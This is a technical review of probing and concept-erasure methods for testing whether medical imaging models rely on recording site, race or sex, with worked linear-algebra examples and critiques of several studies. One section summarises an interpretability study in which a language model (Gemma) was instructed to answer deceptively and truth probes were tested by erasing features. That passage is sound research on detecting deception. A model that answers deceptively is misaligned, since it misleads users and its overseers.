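- **Separate features.** Disease depends only on x₁ and site only on x₂. If an encoder trained on disease keeps only x₁, a site probe fails.
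- **Shared features, unrelated answers.** The patient has the disease if x₁ + x₂ is positive, and the scan comes from hospital A if x₁ − x₂ is positive. The encoder needs both features to detect the disease, so a site probe can be perfect. But if x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the same normal distribution, knowing the hospital does not help to predict the disease.
- **Shared features, related answers.** Disease and site both depend on x₁ + x₂, so a head that predicts one also predicts the other, at least in part.

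A disease model is a concern when the answers are related, and potentially safe when only the features are shared. SPLIT gives a high score in both cases, so Glocker and colleagues call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing use. They compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, which never misses a case but may give any number of false positives.

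Perfect sensitivity requires a probe strong enough to find any site information the rest of the network could use, and linear probes can miss a great deal. False alarms may also be more frequent than the three possibilities suggest, because an encoder trained on disease does not have to discard x₂ when disease and site depend on separate features.

To find out how often SPLIT raises false alarms, the team applied it to encoders that could not have learned to associate race with disease. They used 127,118 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

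| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In all three groups, an encoder trained on ImageNet, without any X-rays, scored practically the same as one trained to find disease. The score of about 0.78 is therefore no evidence that disease training taught the network anything about race. Results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for the ImageNet encoder and both encoders trained on disease.

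The comparison is about where the information comes from, and it can't rule out that the model uses it. A disease head trained on top of the ImageNet encoder could still give weight to race if race helped to predict the labels. The team also trained a network on disease, race and sex together, and it detected disease no better than the network trained on disease alone. This suggests that race and sex add little to the diagnosis. The result would look the same if the disease network had already been using race, but then its representation should have encoded race about as strongly as the joint network's did. Instead, the joint network's AUROC was higher by about 0.17 on average for race and by about 0.07 for sex.

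The team also plotted the main directions of variation in the disease network's representations. Patients with and without disease separated clearly along the first direction, while race and sex formed no visible pattern. The plots are weak evidence about whether the network uses race and sex, because its head can combine many directions, including ones that account for too little variation to be plotted.

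The network's outputs still differed between racial groups after the team resampled the test images so that the groups had equal numbers, similar ages and equal rates of disease. At a fixed threshold, the network detected 72% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients. The distribution of effusion scores for Black patients also differed from those for the other two groups. The network may have used race, but the results could also come from labelling errors, which Glocker and colleagues consider likely and which resampling cannot correct, or from differences in how severe the effusions were. The team reports no strong evidence that the network used race, but does not claim to have ruled it out.

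The answer may also differ for another model trained on the same kind of images. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes an analysis of a chest X-ray foundation model, also with 127,118 images. The model's disease-related features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients, and its performance was uneven across groups.

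### Information that the task did not need

To test more directly whether networks keep information they don't need, researchers can train them on data in which that information doesn't help with the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) did this with networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Verb tense might normally help, so the team trained the networks on 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense and tense could not distinguish one answer from another. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs from the full collection. They then probed both for tense, using other sentences in which it varied. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was.

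The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their networks, which averages its internal states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Word vectors at the start of training | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
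| Tense | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | Random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. It depended much more on whether the network started from pretrained word vectors, which already carried information about tense and number. Similarly, when a disease head is trained on a foundation model, a probe on the representation mostly measures information learned in pretraining.

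The control was imperfect because the team sorted the sentences with an automatic parser, whose labels matched the original probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time. Some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably remained. The experiment shows that the networks did not need the property, but they may still have used it. For example, a network trained only on the past tense might give a different answer if someone changed a sentence to the present.

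An artificial task avoids the parser problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated pairs of strings from the letters a and b, and the network had to predict whether both strings began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter, following one of four rules, and trained a probe to detect whether a string contained a c.

| Where the team inserted c | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy for c |
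|---|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | 100% | 90.3% |
| In first strings that began with a | 100% | 93.6% |
| In all strings that began with a | 100% | 91.1% |
| In both strings whenever the correct answer was "yes" | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, *c* is noise unrelated to the answer, yet the probe detected it 90.3% of the time. The probe did only slightly better when *c* marked every string that began with *a* and so could have helped with the task. The probe scores alone therefore could not distinguish a useless letter from a useful one. When the representation was made smaller, the probe's accuracy fell but the network still solved the task, so spare capacity may be part of the reason networks keep irrelevant information.

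### What would follow if site information were absent

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more meaningful than a positive one. The reason is that absence, unlike presence, has a definite consequence. If the representation z is statistically independent of the site S, then z has the same distribution at every site. The head computes its prediction ŷ from z, so ŷ also has the same distribution at every site. More generally, processing cannot add information, which means that

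I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S).

If the representation contained at most 0.05 bits about the site, and the prediction head received no other input, the prediction could contain no more than 0.05 bits about the site. A head that also receives the patient's ward, or the output of an earlier layer, can get site information from that input.

A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on I(Z;S). Researchers would need an upper bound to establish how much site information the prediction could contain at most, and a failed probe doesn't provide one.

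Ravichander and colleagues tried to make their network discard the letter c. During training, they attached a second classifier to detect c and trained the encoder to make it fail. With c inserted at random and a moderate penalty, the attached classifier had 47.8% accuracy, no better than guessing. But a fresh probe, trained afterwards on the finished representations, detected c 95.3% of the time, more often than when they hadn't tried to remove it. The encoder had learned to make one particular classifier fail without removing the information.

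Even true independence guarantees less than it seems to, because a representation can be independent of the hospital across all patients but depend on it among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals have the disease. Let d be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the rest, and let s be +1 at the first hospital and −1 at the second. If the representation is the single number z = d·s, then z equals d at the first hospital and −d at the second. Since z is +1 for half of the patients at each hospital, it is independent of the hospital, and no site probe on z can do better than guessing. But a head that predicts disease when z is +1 is always right at the first hospital and always wrong at the second.

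Separate probes for each diagnosis would reveal this, because z equals s among diseased patients. If z is independent of the hospital within each diagnosis, a head that uses only z has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate at every hospital in the data. This does not guarantee the same rates at a hospital outside the data, whose scanner may alter the representation in a new way.

Making predictions completely independent of the hospital is also the wrong aim when the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. In the invented example, 30% of patients at hospital A have the disease and 2% at hospital B. An independent predictor must flag the same share of patients, r, at both. Its error rate is then at least |r − 0.30| at A and |r − 0.02| at B, which add up to at least 0.28. If both hospitals supply equally many patients, the average error rate is at least 14%. Calling everyone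 healthy would be wrong for 16%, so an independent predictor can improve on that by at most two percentage points.

### Why decodability is still a warning

Gichoya and colleagues regard the ability of networks to recognise race as "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". They argue that a network that can easily extract a characteristic can learn to exploit any correlation between it and the labels, and that developers who don't know this will not look for the problem. This argument does not require evidence that any given model uses race.

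A version of the two-entry example shows how readily this happens. Suppose d matches the true diagnosis in only 80% of patients and s matches it in 90%, with independent errors, and half of the patients have the disease. The best prediction from both entries has the log-odds

ln(0.8/0.2)·d + ln(0.9/0.1)·s = 1.39d + 2.20s.

Logistic regression approaches these weights as the training set grows. Since the site has the larger weight, the head predicts from the site whenever the two entries disagree. Ordinary training therefore produces head B. In a population where site and disease are unrelated, head B's accuracy is 50%, although d alone would give 80%.

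If the disease entry d matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients, its weight rises to 2.94 and it determines the yes-or-no answer. The site still affects the probability. When d is +1, the head gives 99% at one hospital and 68% at the other.

The weight on s depends on its correlation with the diagnosis, not on how well a probe can decode it. If s matched the diagnosis in only half of the patients, its weight would be ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, but a site probe would still score 100%. So a decodable site is a likely shortcut when it correlates with the label in the training data and the evidence of disease in the representation is imperfect. Both conditions are common in medicine, and researchers can check both without inspecting the head.

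Decodable information can also be hard to remove from the images. Gichoya and colleagues found that one ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 when they reduced the resolution to 160 × 160 pixels, and was between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred images. They doubt that developers can make a model blind to race, and recommend measuring the model's performance separately by race, sex and age.

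At one point they go further and write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments don't support this. The team acknowledges that it found no new disparities in performance and relied on ones that earlier studies had reported. A disparity in a model that can recognise race may have another cause, and Glocker and colleagues give an example. On the original CheXpert test set, their network wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as "no finding", compared with 20% for White and Asian patients. The same gap appeared when they used a network trained on a different collection, MIMIC-CXR. It disappeared when they balanced the test set for age, race and disease, so the gap came from the mix of patients in the test set. (The difference for pleural effusion remained.)

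The probe score also does not indicate how large the harm will be. Brown and colleagues found models that encoded age about equally but differed in fairness.

The warning matters most for foundation models, because many developers will train their own heads on the same frozen encoder. One hospital's head may depend on site information that another's doesn't use, so whether "the model" uses the site depends on the head. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about language. They reject probing as a way to find out what a network relies on for its own task, but consider it useful for finding out what information a representation makes available for later tasks. To learn whether a particular head uses the site information, researchers have to include that head in the test, for example by erasing the information from the representation and checking whether the predictions change.

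## What do erasure and the model's weights show about use?

For a linear disease head, a short calculation shows how much a prediction depends on any one direction in the representation. The head's score is w·z + b. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the site information. Erasing u means subtracting the part of z that lies along it:

z′ = z − (u·z)u.

If the head stays fixed, its score changes by

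w·z′ − w·z = −(w·u)(u·z).

The factor w·u measures how closely the head's weights w align with the direction u, and u·z measures how far the recording lies along u. If w and u are at right angles, erasing u leaves every prediction unchanged, even if a probe can identify the hospital perfectly from u.

The earlier head with the score 2d + s gave a patient with the disease a probability of 95% at one hospital and 73% at the other. Erasing the hospital entry s leaves the score 2d, and the probability becomes 88% at both. None of the yes-or-no answers change, so researchers who looked only at accuracy would miss the head's dependence on the hospital.

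### Finding the direction to erase

Real representations have no entry labelled s, so researchers estimate the site direction from recordings whose site they know. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a linear probe to predict the site, erase the direction of its weight vector from the representations, and repeat with a new probe until new probes do no better than guessing. This often takes more than one round because several directions can each partly reveal the site.

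Another option is to use a single projection to remove the direction between the two sites' average representations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this kind of projection with 35 rounds of nullspace projection for erasing gender from word vectors. The two methods were about equally good at keeping linear classifiers from recovering gender, but the single projection changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. The 35 rounds did better on one test of bias in word vectors.

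One projection can suffice because a linear probe needs a difference in averages. If the average representation is the same at both sites, no linear probe can have a lower expected cross-entropy than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible in mean squared distance. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write the edit as

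r(z) = z − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (z − μ).

Here μ is the average of z, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Multiplying by Σ^{−1/2} rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, and P then picks out the site direction. For two sites whose averages differ by the vector δ, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − [v·(z − μ) / (v·δ)] δ, where v = Σ⁻¹δ.

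The vector v is the direction of the least-squares linear probe. LEACE therefore uses a probe to estimate how much site signal a recording contains. It subtracts that signal along δ, the direction in which the sites' averages differ, so the head's score changes in proportion to w·δ, not w·v.

The sites' averages match exactly only on the recordings that researchers used to fit the edit. Even in those recordings, nonlinear probes may identify the site, because the sites can differ in ways other than their averages.

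### Why a probe's weights can mislead

The vectors v and δ can point in quite different directions. Suppose a representation has two entries, each with a variance of 1 within a site and a covariance of 0.5 between them. Hospital A's average is higher than B's by 1 on the first entry and by 0.5 on the second, so

Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and δ = (1, 0.5).

(Using the covariance within a site instead of the overall covariance changes the length of v but not its direction.) The best linear probe points along

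Σ⁻¹δ = (4/3) · [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] · (1, 0.5) = (1, 0).

The probe gives the second entry no weight, although that entry also differs between the hospitals. The difference is exactly what the second entry's correlation with the first predicts, so the second entry adds nothing to a probe that already uses the first.

A disease head with weights (0, 1) has an average output 0.5 higher at hospital A, even though the cosine between its weights and the probe's is zero, which alone would suggest that the head doesn't use the site. The table shows what each kind of erasure does, with the overall averages set to zero.

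| Edit | Representation afterwards | Difference in the head's average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z₁, z₂) | 0.5 |
| One round of nullspace projection | (0, z₂) | 0.5 |
| Two rounds of nullspace projection | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean-difference projection | (0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂, 0.8z₂ − 0.4z₁) | 0 |
| LEACE | (0, z₂ − 0.5z₁) | 0 |

The first round of nullspace projection doesn't affect the head, and the second destroys the whole representation. LEACE and mean-difference projection remove the difference between hospitals but leave information the head can use. LEACE changes the representation less, by an average squared distance of 1.56 compared with 1.71 for mean-difference projection, if the hospitals supply equal numbers of recordings.

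Weights can also suggest a dependence that isn't there. A head with weights (−0.5, 1) has a cosine of −0.45 with the probe, but its average output is the same at both hospitals because the hospital differences cancel out (−0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0).

A difference in average output between hospitals doesn't prove that the head uses the site either. If the second entry measures disease and hospital A has sicker patients, the head should give higher scores there. The 0.5 counts as use of the site only if the same patient's second entry would have been different at the other hospital.

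### Comparing the weights of two heads

Wong, Pegios and colleagues proposed a test based on such angles in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, presented in July 2026. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise whether a fetal ultrasound image showed the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to identify which of three scanner models had produced the image. The probe reached an AUROC of 91.4%, compared with 99.8% for a network trained entirely on that task.

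Wong and colleagues calculated the cosine between the anatomy head's weight vectors and the scanner probe's to see whether the head used this information. They first dropped directions in which the representations hardly varied, keeping at least 50 principal components and enough to account for 99% of the variance. The cosines were consistently low, even in a network trained on anatomy and scanner together, which had a scanner AUROC of 99.7%.

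The team then built two training sets to check that the method could detect a shortcut. The balanced set had 300 images of each body part from each scanner. In the biased set, about 70% of the images of each body part came from a single scanner. Networks trained on the two sets predicted both anatomy and scanner about equally well, so a researcher could not have told from probe scores which network had learned from biased data. In the weights, however, alignment between anatomy and scanner stayed within the range expected by chance after balanced training and rose after biased training, most clearly in networks trained on both tasks.

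This is good evidence that weights can contain information that probe scores miss. But Wong and colleagues acknowledge that higher alignment does not show the direction of the dependence. In the biased set, scanner and body part each predict the other, so the anatomy head may have used scanner traces, or the scanner head may have used anatomy.

Their reference range for chance is also questionable because it comes from comparing the heads of networks they trained separately for different tasks. An entry in one network's representation need not represent the same thing as the corresponding entry in another's, so even closely related tasks could produce cosines near zero. Two heads on the same encoder may align by chance more often than heads from separate networks.

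The team goes too far in claiming that low alignment rules out a shortcut as the reason for poor performance on a new scanner. In the two-entry example, the cosine is zero even though the head's output differs between hospitals. Principal component analysis does not help there, because explaining 99% of the variance takes both components, and keeping both only rotates the axes. Comparing the outputs of the disease head and the site probe would reveal the connection, because their scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each hospital.

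The method gave mixed results on SA-SonoNet, an existing network that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The network's output aligned only weakly with scanner type but moderately with cervical length, an established clinical predictor. It also aligned moderately with pixel spacing, an acquisition setting that the network receives as an input. It aligned strongly with birth weight, but the team regards that alignment as meaningless because the probe could barely predict birth weight, with an AUROC of only 61.2%.

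In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes to recognise true statements from the internal states of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% however strongly they regularised the probe, but the features with the largest weights changed. They compared each probe's top 30 features with those of an unregularised probe, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap fell from 0.62 with weak regularisation to 0.07 with strong. If a site probe behaves the same way, its alignment with the disease head could depend on regularisation strength, which hardly affects its accuracy.

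### Checking alignment by erasing features

For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a probe without such a setting and tested its alignments by erasure. They instructed Gemma to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. A sparse autoencoder then rewrote the model's internal state as a sum of feature vectors,

z ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activity, which is zero for most features at any one time. This autoencoder had 16,384 features. The team ranked them by how closely dᵢ aligned with the truth probe, and separately by how sensitive Gemma's answer was to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

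Erasing a feature meant subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the internal state and running the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares sets of 16 features.

| Features erased | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score, including activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
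| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Erasing the features most aligned with the probe affected the probe more than erasing those high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. It also removed more of the internal state (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Erasing larger sets of features high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for an equally large set high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features.

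Ranking by alignment may have done so poorly because it leaves out activity. Erasing a single direction changes a linear score by the product of alignment and activity. When the team took activity into account, the set found with the probe was the most influential in the table.

Erasing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the probe was relevant to the model's behaviour, despite the paper's title. The result concerns which features account for this effect. It comes from one language model, one layer and one autoencoder, and does not show how often site probes on medical encoders are misleading.

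### Erasing information while the network stays fixed

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used erasure to test whether a model uses a property. In one experiment, it removed part-of-speech information from the representations of the language model BERT, passed the edited representations to the unchanged word-prediction layer, and measured how the predictions changed. Across its experiments, a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property for its task. To test whether a disease model uses recording site, researchers would erase hospital information from the representations that enter the disease-prediction head and compare the new predictions with the originals.

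A change in the predictions could also come from general damage to the representation, so the experiment needs a control that erases random directions. Erasing the same number of random directions is not always enough. In a representation with 1,024 entries, a random direction accounts on average for 1/1,024 of the variance. Site directions can account for far more, as Kömen and colleagues found in tissue slides. Erasing them would then disturb the representation more than the control does, even if the head does not use site.

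Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used a stricter control. In models trained on both images and text, they erased the direction between the average text and image representations while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, erasing it at one layer lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. Erasing any one of 101 random directions had a smaller effect.

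They also erased random directions chosen to remove as much of the internal state as the real one did. Across the first eight layers, erasing the real direction lowered performance by 15.2 points more on spatial tasks than on logic tasks. For the matched random directions, the average difference was −1.9 points, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the effect. The logic tasks are a useful second control because general damage should affect them too. A recording-site experiment could likewise use a task for which the site gives no clue to the answer.

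Zhang and colleagues used a probe to decode spatial information from the image-understanding pathway of two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. Erasing the corresponding direction damaged performance broadly, not just on spatial tasks, and none of the larger sets of directions they tried had a selective effect. They conclude that the models' text reasoning does not depend on this pathway for spatial information. That conclusion is less secure because the broad damage could hide a smaller effect specific to spatial tasks.

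*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applied erasure to 63 standard signal features, such as the power in each frequency band, in three pretrained EEG encoders (CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM). It used five tasks, including detecting depression, seizures and sleep stages, which gave 945 combinations of feature, encoder and task. For each combination, the researchers found the layer from which a linear probe predicted the feature best, erased the feature there, and ran the remaining layers and the disease head without retraining them.

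A feature counted as used if erasing it lowered the test score by an amount clearly above zero, the result survived a correction for testing 63 features, and the drop was larger than from erasing a random subspace. The feature passed this test in 648 of the 847 combinations where probes could decode it. In the other 199, almost a quarter, it showed no detectable use, even though the test was fairly generous.

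Several details make the 648 less certain:

- Many of the features are strongly correlated, so erasing one also removes part of others.
- The random subspace matched the number of values that describe a feature, but not necessarily the number of directions erased or the variance removed.
- The confidence intervals come from resampling segments of recordings, not people, and are probably too narrow.
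- Six features tie for the largest drop, 0.529, which the paper attributes to saturation of the score. Identical drops suggest that erasure made the head's output useless in the same way each time, not that the six features contribute equally.

The eraser was also simpler than LEACE. It removed the directions in which the representation varied with the feature without rescaling by Σ, so it could remove more of the representation than necessary. For a variable with two values, such as which of two hospitals a recording came from, this method is the mean-difference projection. Recording site was not among the 63 features, so the study does not show whether these encoders' disease heads use it.

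### Retraining the head answers a different question

Some researchers train a new head after erasure instead of keeping the original one. Suppose half the patients have the disease, and a disease entry d and a hospital entry s each match the diagnosis in 90% of patients. A head that predicts only from s is 90% accurate. Deleting s lowers that head's accuracy to 50%, which is chance. A new head trained after the deletion can use d and reach 90% again, so the measured drop is zero even though the original head depended entirely on the hospital entry.

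Erasure can also leave a fixed head's accuracy unchanged while lowering the best accuracy a retrained head can reach. If d matches the diagnosis in only 80% of patients, a head that predicts only from d loses no accuracy when s is deleted, but the accuracy of the best possible head falls from 90% to 80%. Testing a fixed head shows whether an existing model depends on the erased information, while retraining the head shows how much accuracy is lost without it. Retraining is a reasonable test for a foundation model whose users will train their own heads.

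In a study of chest X-rays, Kim and colleagues tested all 1,440 combinations of 24 patient attributes, 10 findings such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and six foundation models. For each combination, they used a linear regression to predict the representation from the attribute, subtracted the prediction, trained a new logistic regression head on what remained, and measured how far its AUROC fell. The table gives averages for four attributes.

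| Attribute | How well a linear probe predicted it | Fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.012 |

Removing sex, the easiest attribute to decode, made almost no difference, while removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, had the largest effect. Across all combinations, how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding explained 50.6% of the variation in the drops. For attributes with two values, adding the probe's score to the analysis explained only another 0.6%. This fits the way logistic regression sets its weights.

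Association with the findings is only part of the explanation, though. Race and age had similar average associations, but removing age had eight times the effect of removing race. Kim and colleagues suggest that the association for race was concentrated in a few findings and came largely from other illnesses.

They call their measure associational and do not claim that it shows what causes a prediction. For example, heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect in and around the lungs, which are among the findings the heads had to detect. Subtracting what heart failure predicts therefore removes some of the visible evidence for those findings, so the fall of 0.018 does not mean that the models used heart failure as a shortcut.

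The drops also overlap. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of their separate drops. When the regression removed one of these variables, it evidently also removed some information about the others.

The small drops for sex and race are evidence only about linear use. A small neural network could still identify both after the subtraction, so a nonlinear head might use them. To check this, the team transformed the representation nonlinearly and repeated the erasure for five attributes, with random directions as a control. Erasing heart failure and age again had the largest effects. The effects for sex and race were about a fifth as large as the effect for heart failure, but not zero.

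The neural network's success after the subtraction may also reflect site information that the subtraction added. *LEACE* shows that if the label of every recording is known, subtracting a regression prediction is the smallest edit that removes the linear signal. But this edit uses the label, so it can add information about it. Suppose one entry of z is 1 for 90% of hospital A's recordings and 10% of hospital B's, and 0 for the rest. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves A's recordings with 0.1 or −0.9 and B's with 0.9 or −0.1. The averages now agree, so a linear probe fails, but all four values are different, so a nonlinear probe can identify the hospital every time. Before the subtraction, no probe could exceed 90% accuracy if the hospitals supplied equally many recordings. Ordinary LEACE calculates its edit from z alone, so it can't add site information in this way.

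### When erasure removes the disease as well

Erasure can make a head look dependent on site when it isn't. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace one such failure to the probe, which they prove can give weight to disease features even when the site features alone identify every site perfectly.

Suppose, for example, that z has a disease entry and a site entry. The disease head's score is the disease entry, so it doesn't use the site entry. The following four kinds of recording are equally common.

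| Hospital | Disease | z | Head's score | Score after one round of nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A | No | (−1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| B | Yes | (1, −3) | 1 | 2 |
| B | No | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The sign of the site entry always identifies the hospital, and disease is equally common at both. But a linear probe that maximises the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest recordings, gives the two entries equal weight. The recordings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are closest to the boundary, and the boundary is further from them when the probe also uses the disease entry. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough.

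Erasing the probe's direction then removes part of the disease signal. The head's score becomes 0 for half of the recordings, so its predictions for them are at chance, and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Someone who saw only this drop would conclude that the head had used the hospital information. Kumar and colleagues object to amnesic probing for this reason.

Further rounds can make the damage worse, because each one removes another direction and none restores what earlier rounds removed. In the team's experiments on four datasets, mostly of text, nullspace projection removed more task information as the correlation between the task and the unwanted variable increased. Eventually the main classifier did no better than chance. When the team started with a classifier that didn't use the unwanted variable, the procedure either made it less accurate or made it depend on that variable.

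This objection applies to methods that take the direction from a probe. In the example, hospital A's average is (0, 2) and hospital B's is (0, −2), so mean-difference projection erases only the site entry and leaves the head's scores unchanged. LEACE does the same here.

Erasure methods based on averages also remove some of the disease signal when the disease is more common at one hospital, because that signal is then part of the difference between the hospitals' averages. In the extreme case, where z contains only the diagnosis, LEACE erases the diagnosis completely. The head then fails even though neither it nor the representation contains any scanner information.

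He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure. Suppose that, after erasure, the two hospitals have the same average representation within each diagnosis: m₁ for patients with the disease and m₀ for the rest. If 30% of A's patients and 2% of B's have the disease, the hospitals' overall averages still differ by

(0.30 − 0.02)(m₁ − m₀) = 0.28(m₁ − m₀).

The overall averages can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, which leaves no linear disease signal. So an edit that equalises the overall averages must either destroy that signal or leave a site difference among patients with the same diagnosis.

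The team demonstrated the problem on chest X-rays from the CANDID-PTX collection. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the variable to erase was the presence of a chest tube. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A classifier trained to find tubes nevertheless did worse than a simple guess based on the diagnosis, so that test alone might suggest that the erasure had worked. Similar information remained in all four image encoders that the team tested on pairs of attributes in face photographs.

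Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference within each diagnosis instead of the overall difference. On the X-rays, it avoided most of the loss in linear pneumothorax detection that LEACE caused, while tubes remained about as detectable within each diagnosis as after LEACE. They designed it to protect privacy when hospitals share representations, but it would also improve a test of whether a model uses site information. If a fixed disease head gets worse after researchers erase only the site differences within each diagnosis, the hospitals' different disease rates no longer explain the drop, though differences in severity still might. Like separate probes for each diagnosis, TC-LEACE needs both patients and healthy people from each site.

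## What do changes to the inputs or the training show about use?

Erasure changes a network's internal representation. Researchers can instead change the input recording, or train new networks under conditions that make a site shortcut more or less likely.

| What researchers change | What they compare | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Site traces in a recording | One network's predictions for two versions of the recording | This network responds to the traces |
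| The correlation between site and diagnosis in the training data | Networks trained on different data | This way of training turns the correlation into a decision rule |
| How strongly the encoder stores the site | Networks trained on the same data | The predictions depend on how much site information the encoder stores |

Only editing the recordings tests the network that a hospital plans to use. Changing the correlation or the encoding requires training new networks, which may learn different rules.

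### Changing the site's traces in a recording

A counterfactual input is a recording as it would have looked if one thing had been different, such as the same patient's X-ray taken at hospital B instead of hospital A. Researchers run the unchanged network on both versions and subtract one prediction from the other. If the edit is perfect, any difference shows that the network used the changed information for that patient.

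A network can respond erratically to an unfamiliar scanner without having linked that scanner to disease, so a change in its predictions does not by itself establish a shortcut. A shortcut should shift predictions in a particular direction. If the disease was more common at hospital A in the training data, adding A's traces to an image from hospital B should raise the predicted probability of disease, and the reverse edit should lower it.

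In pathology, researchers can get a real counterfactual by rescanning the same slide on another machine. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) did this with three scanners and three models that grade prostate cancer. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Average agreement between scanners on the cancer grade was 0.956 for one model, 0.929 for a model based on Virchow2 and 0.905 for one based on UNI. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the remaining grades differed by one step. Linear probes identify the medical centre almost perfectly from both Virchow2 and UNI, so these results fit the view that a model can encode site information without it having much effect on the answer. But centres also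 differ in staining and patients, and rescanning doesn't test the effect of those differences.

The measured effect depends on which output researchers compare. *UWarp* (2025) tested a network that predicts whether chemotherapy will eliminate a patient's breast cancer. The test used 50 slides and five scanners, and the network's predictions agreed better across scanners for whole slides than for small patches. A slide's prediction is the median of its patches' predictions, so some of the scanner's effect on single patches cancels out. A test of whether the scanner affects diagnosis should therefore compare the output that the doctor sees.

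*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* summarises the disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of the network's scores for each specimen across scanners by the absolute value of their mean, then averaging over specimens. The result is hard to interpret because the scores are logits, the values before conversion to probabilities. Logits of 4.0 and 4.4 give a ratio of 0.05, while −0.1 and 0.3 give a ratio of 2, although the scanners differ by 0.4 in both cases. A few specimens with a mean logit near zero can dominate the average.

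Rescans also need a baseline, because even two scans from the same machine differ slightly. *SCORPION* (2025) had to align its scans with software before cutting out matching patches. Scanning repeatedly on one scanner and aligning the scans the same way would show how much disagreement arises without a change of scanner.

### Generating the missing version

Most recordings have no second version from another site, so researchers generate one. In *Improved multi-site Parkinson's disease classification using neuroimaging data with counterfactual inference*, Vigneshwaran, Wilms and colleagues (2023) did this for 70 measurements from each person's brain MRI, mostly the volumes of brain regions. Their data came from 415 people at six sites. They assumed that the site affects every measurement and that the measurements do not affect one another. They then trained a normalizing flow, a network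 whose calculation can be run backwards, to model how the measurements depend on the site and on individual variation.

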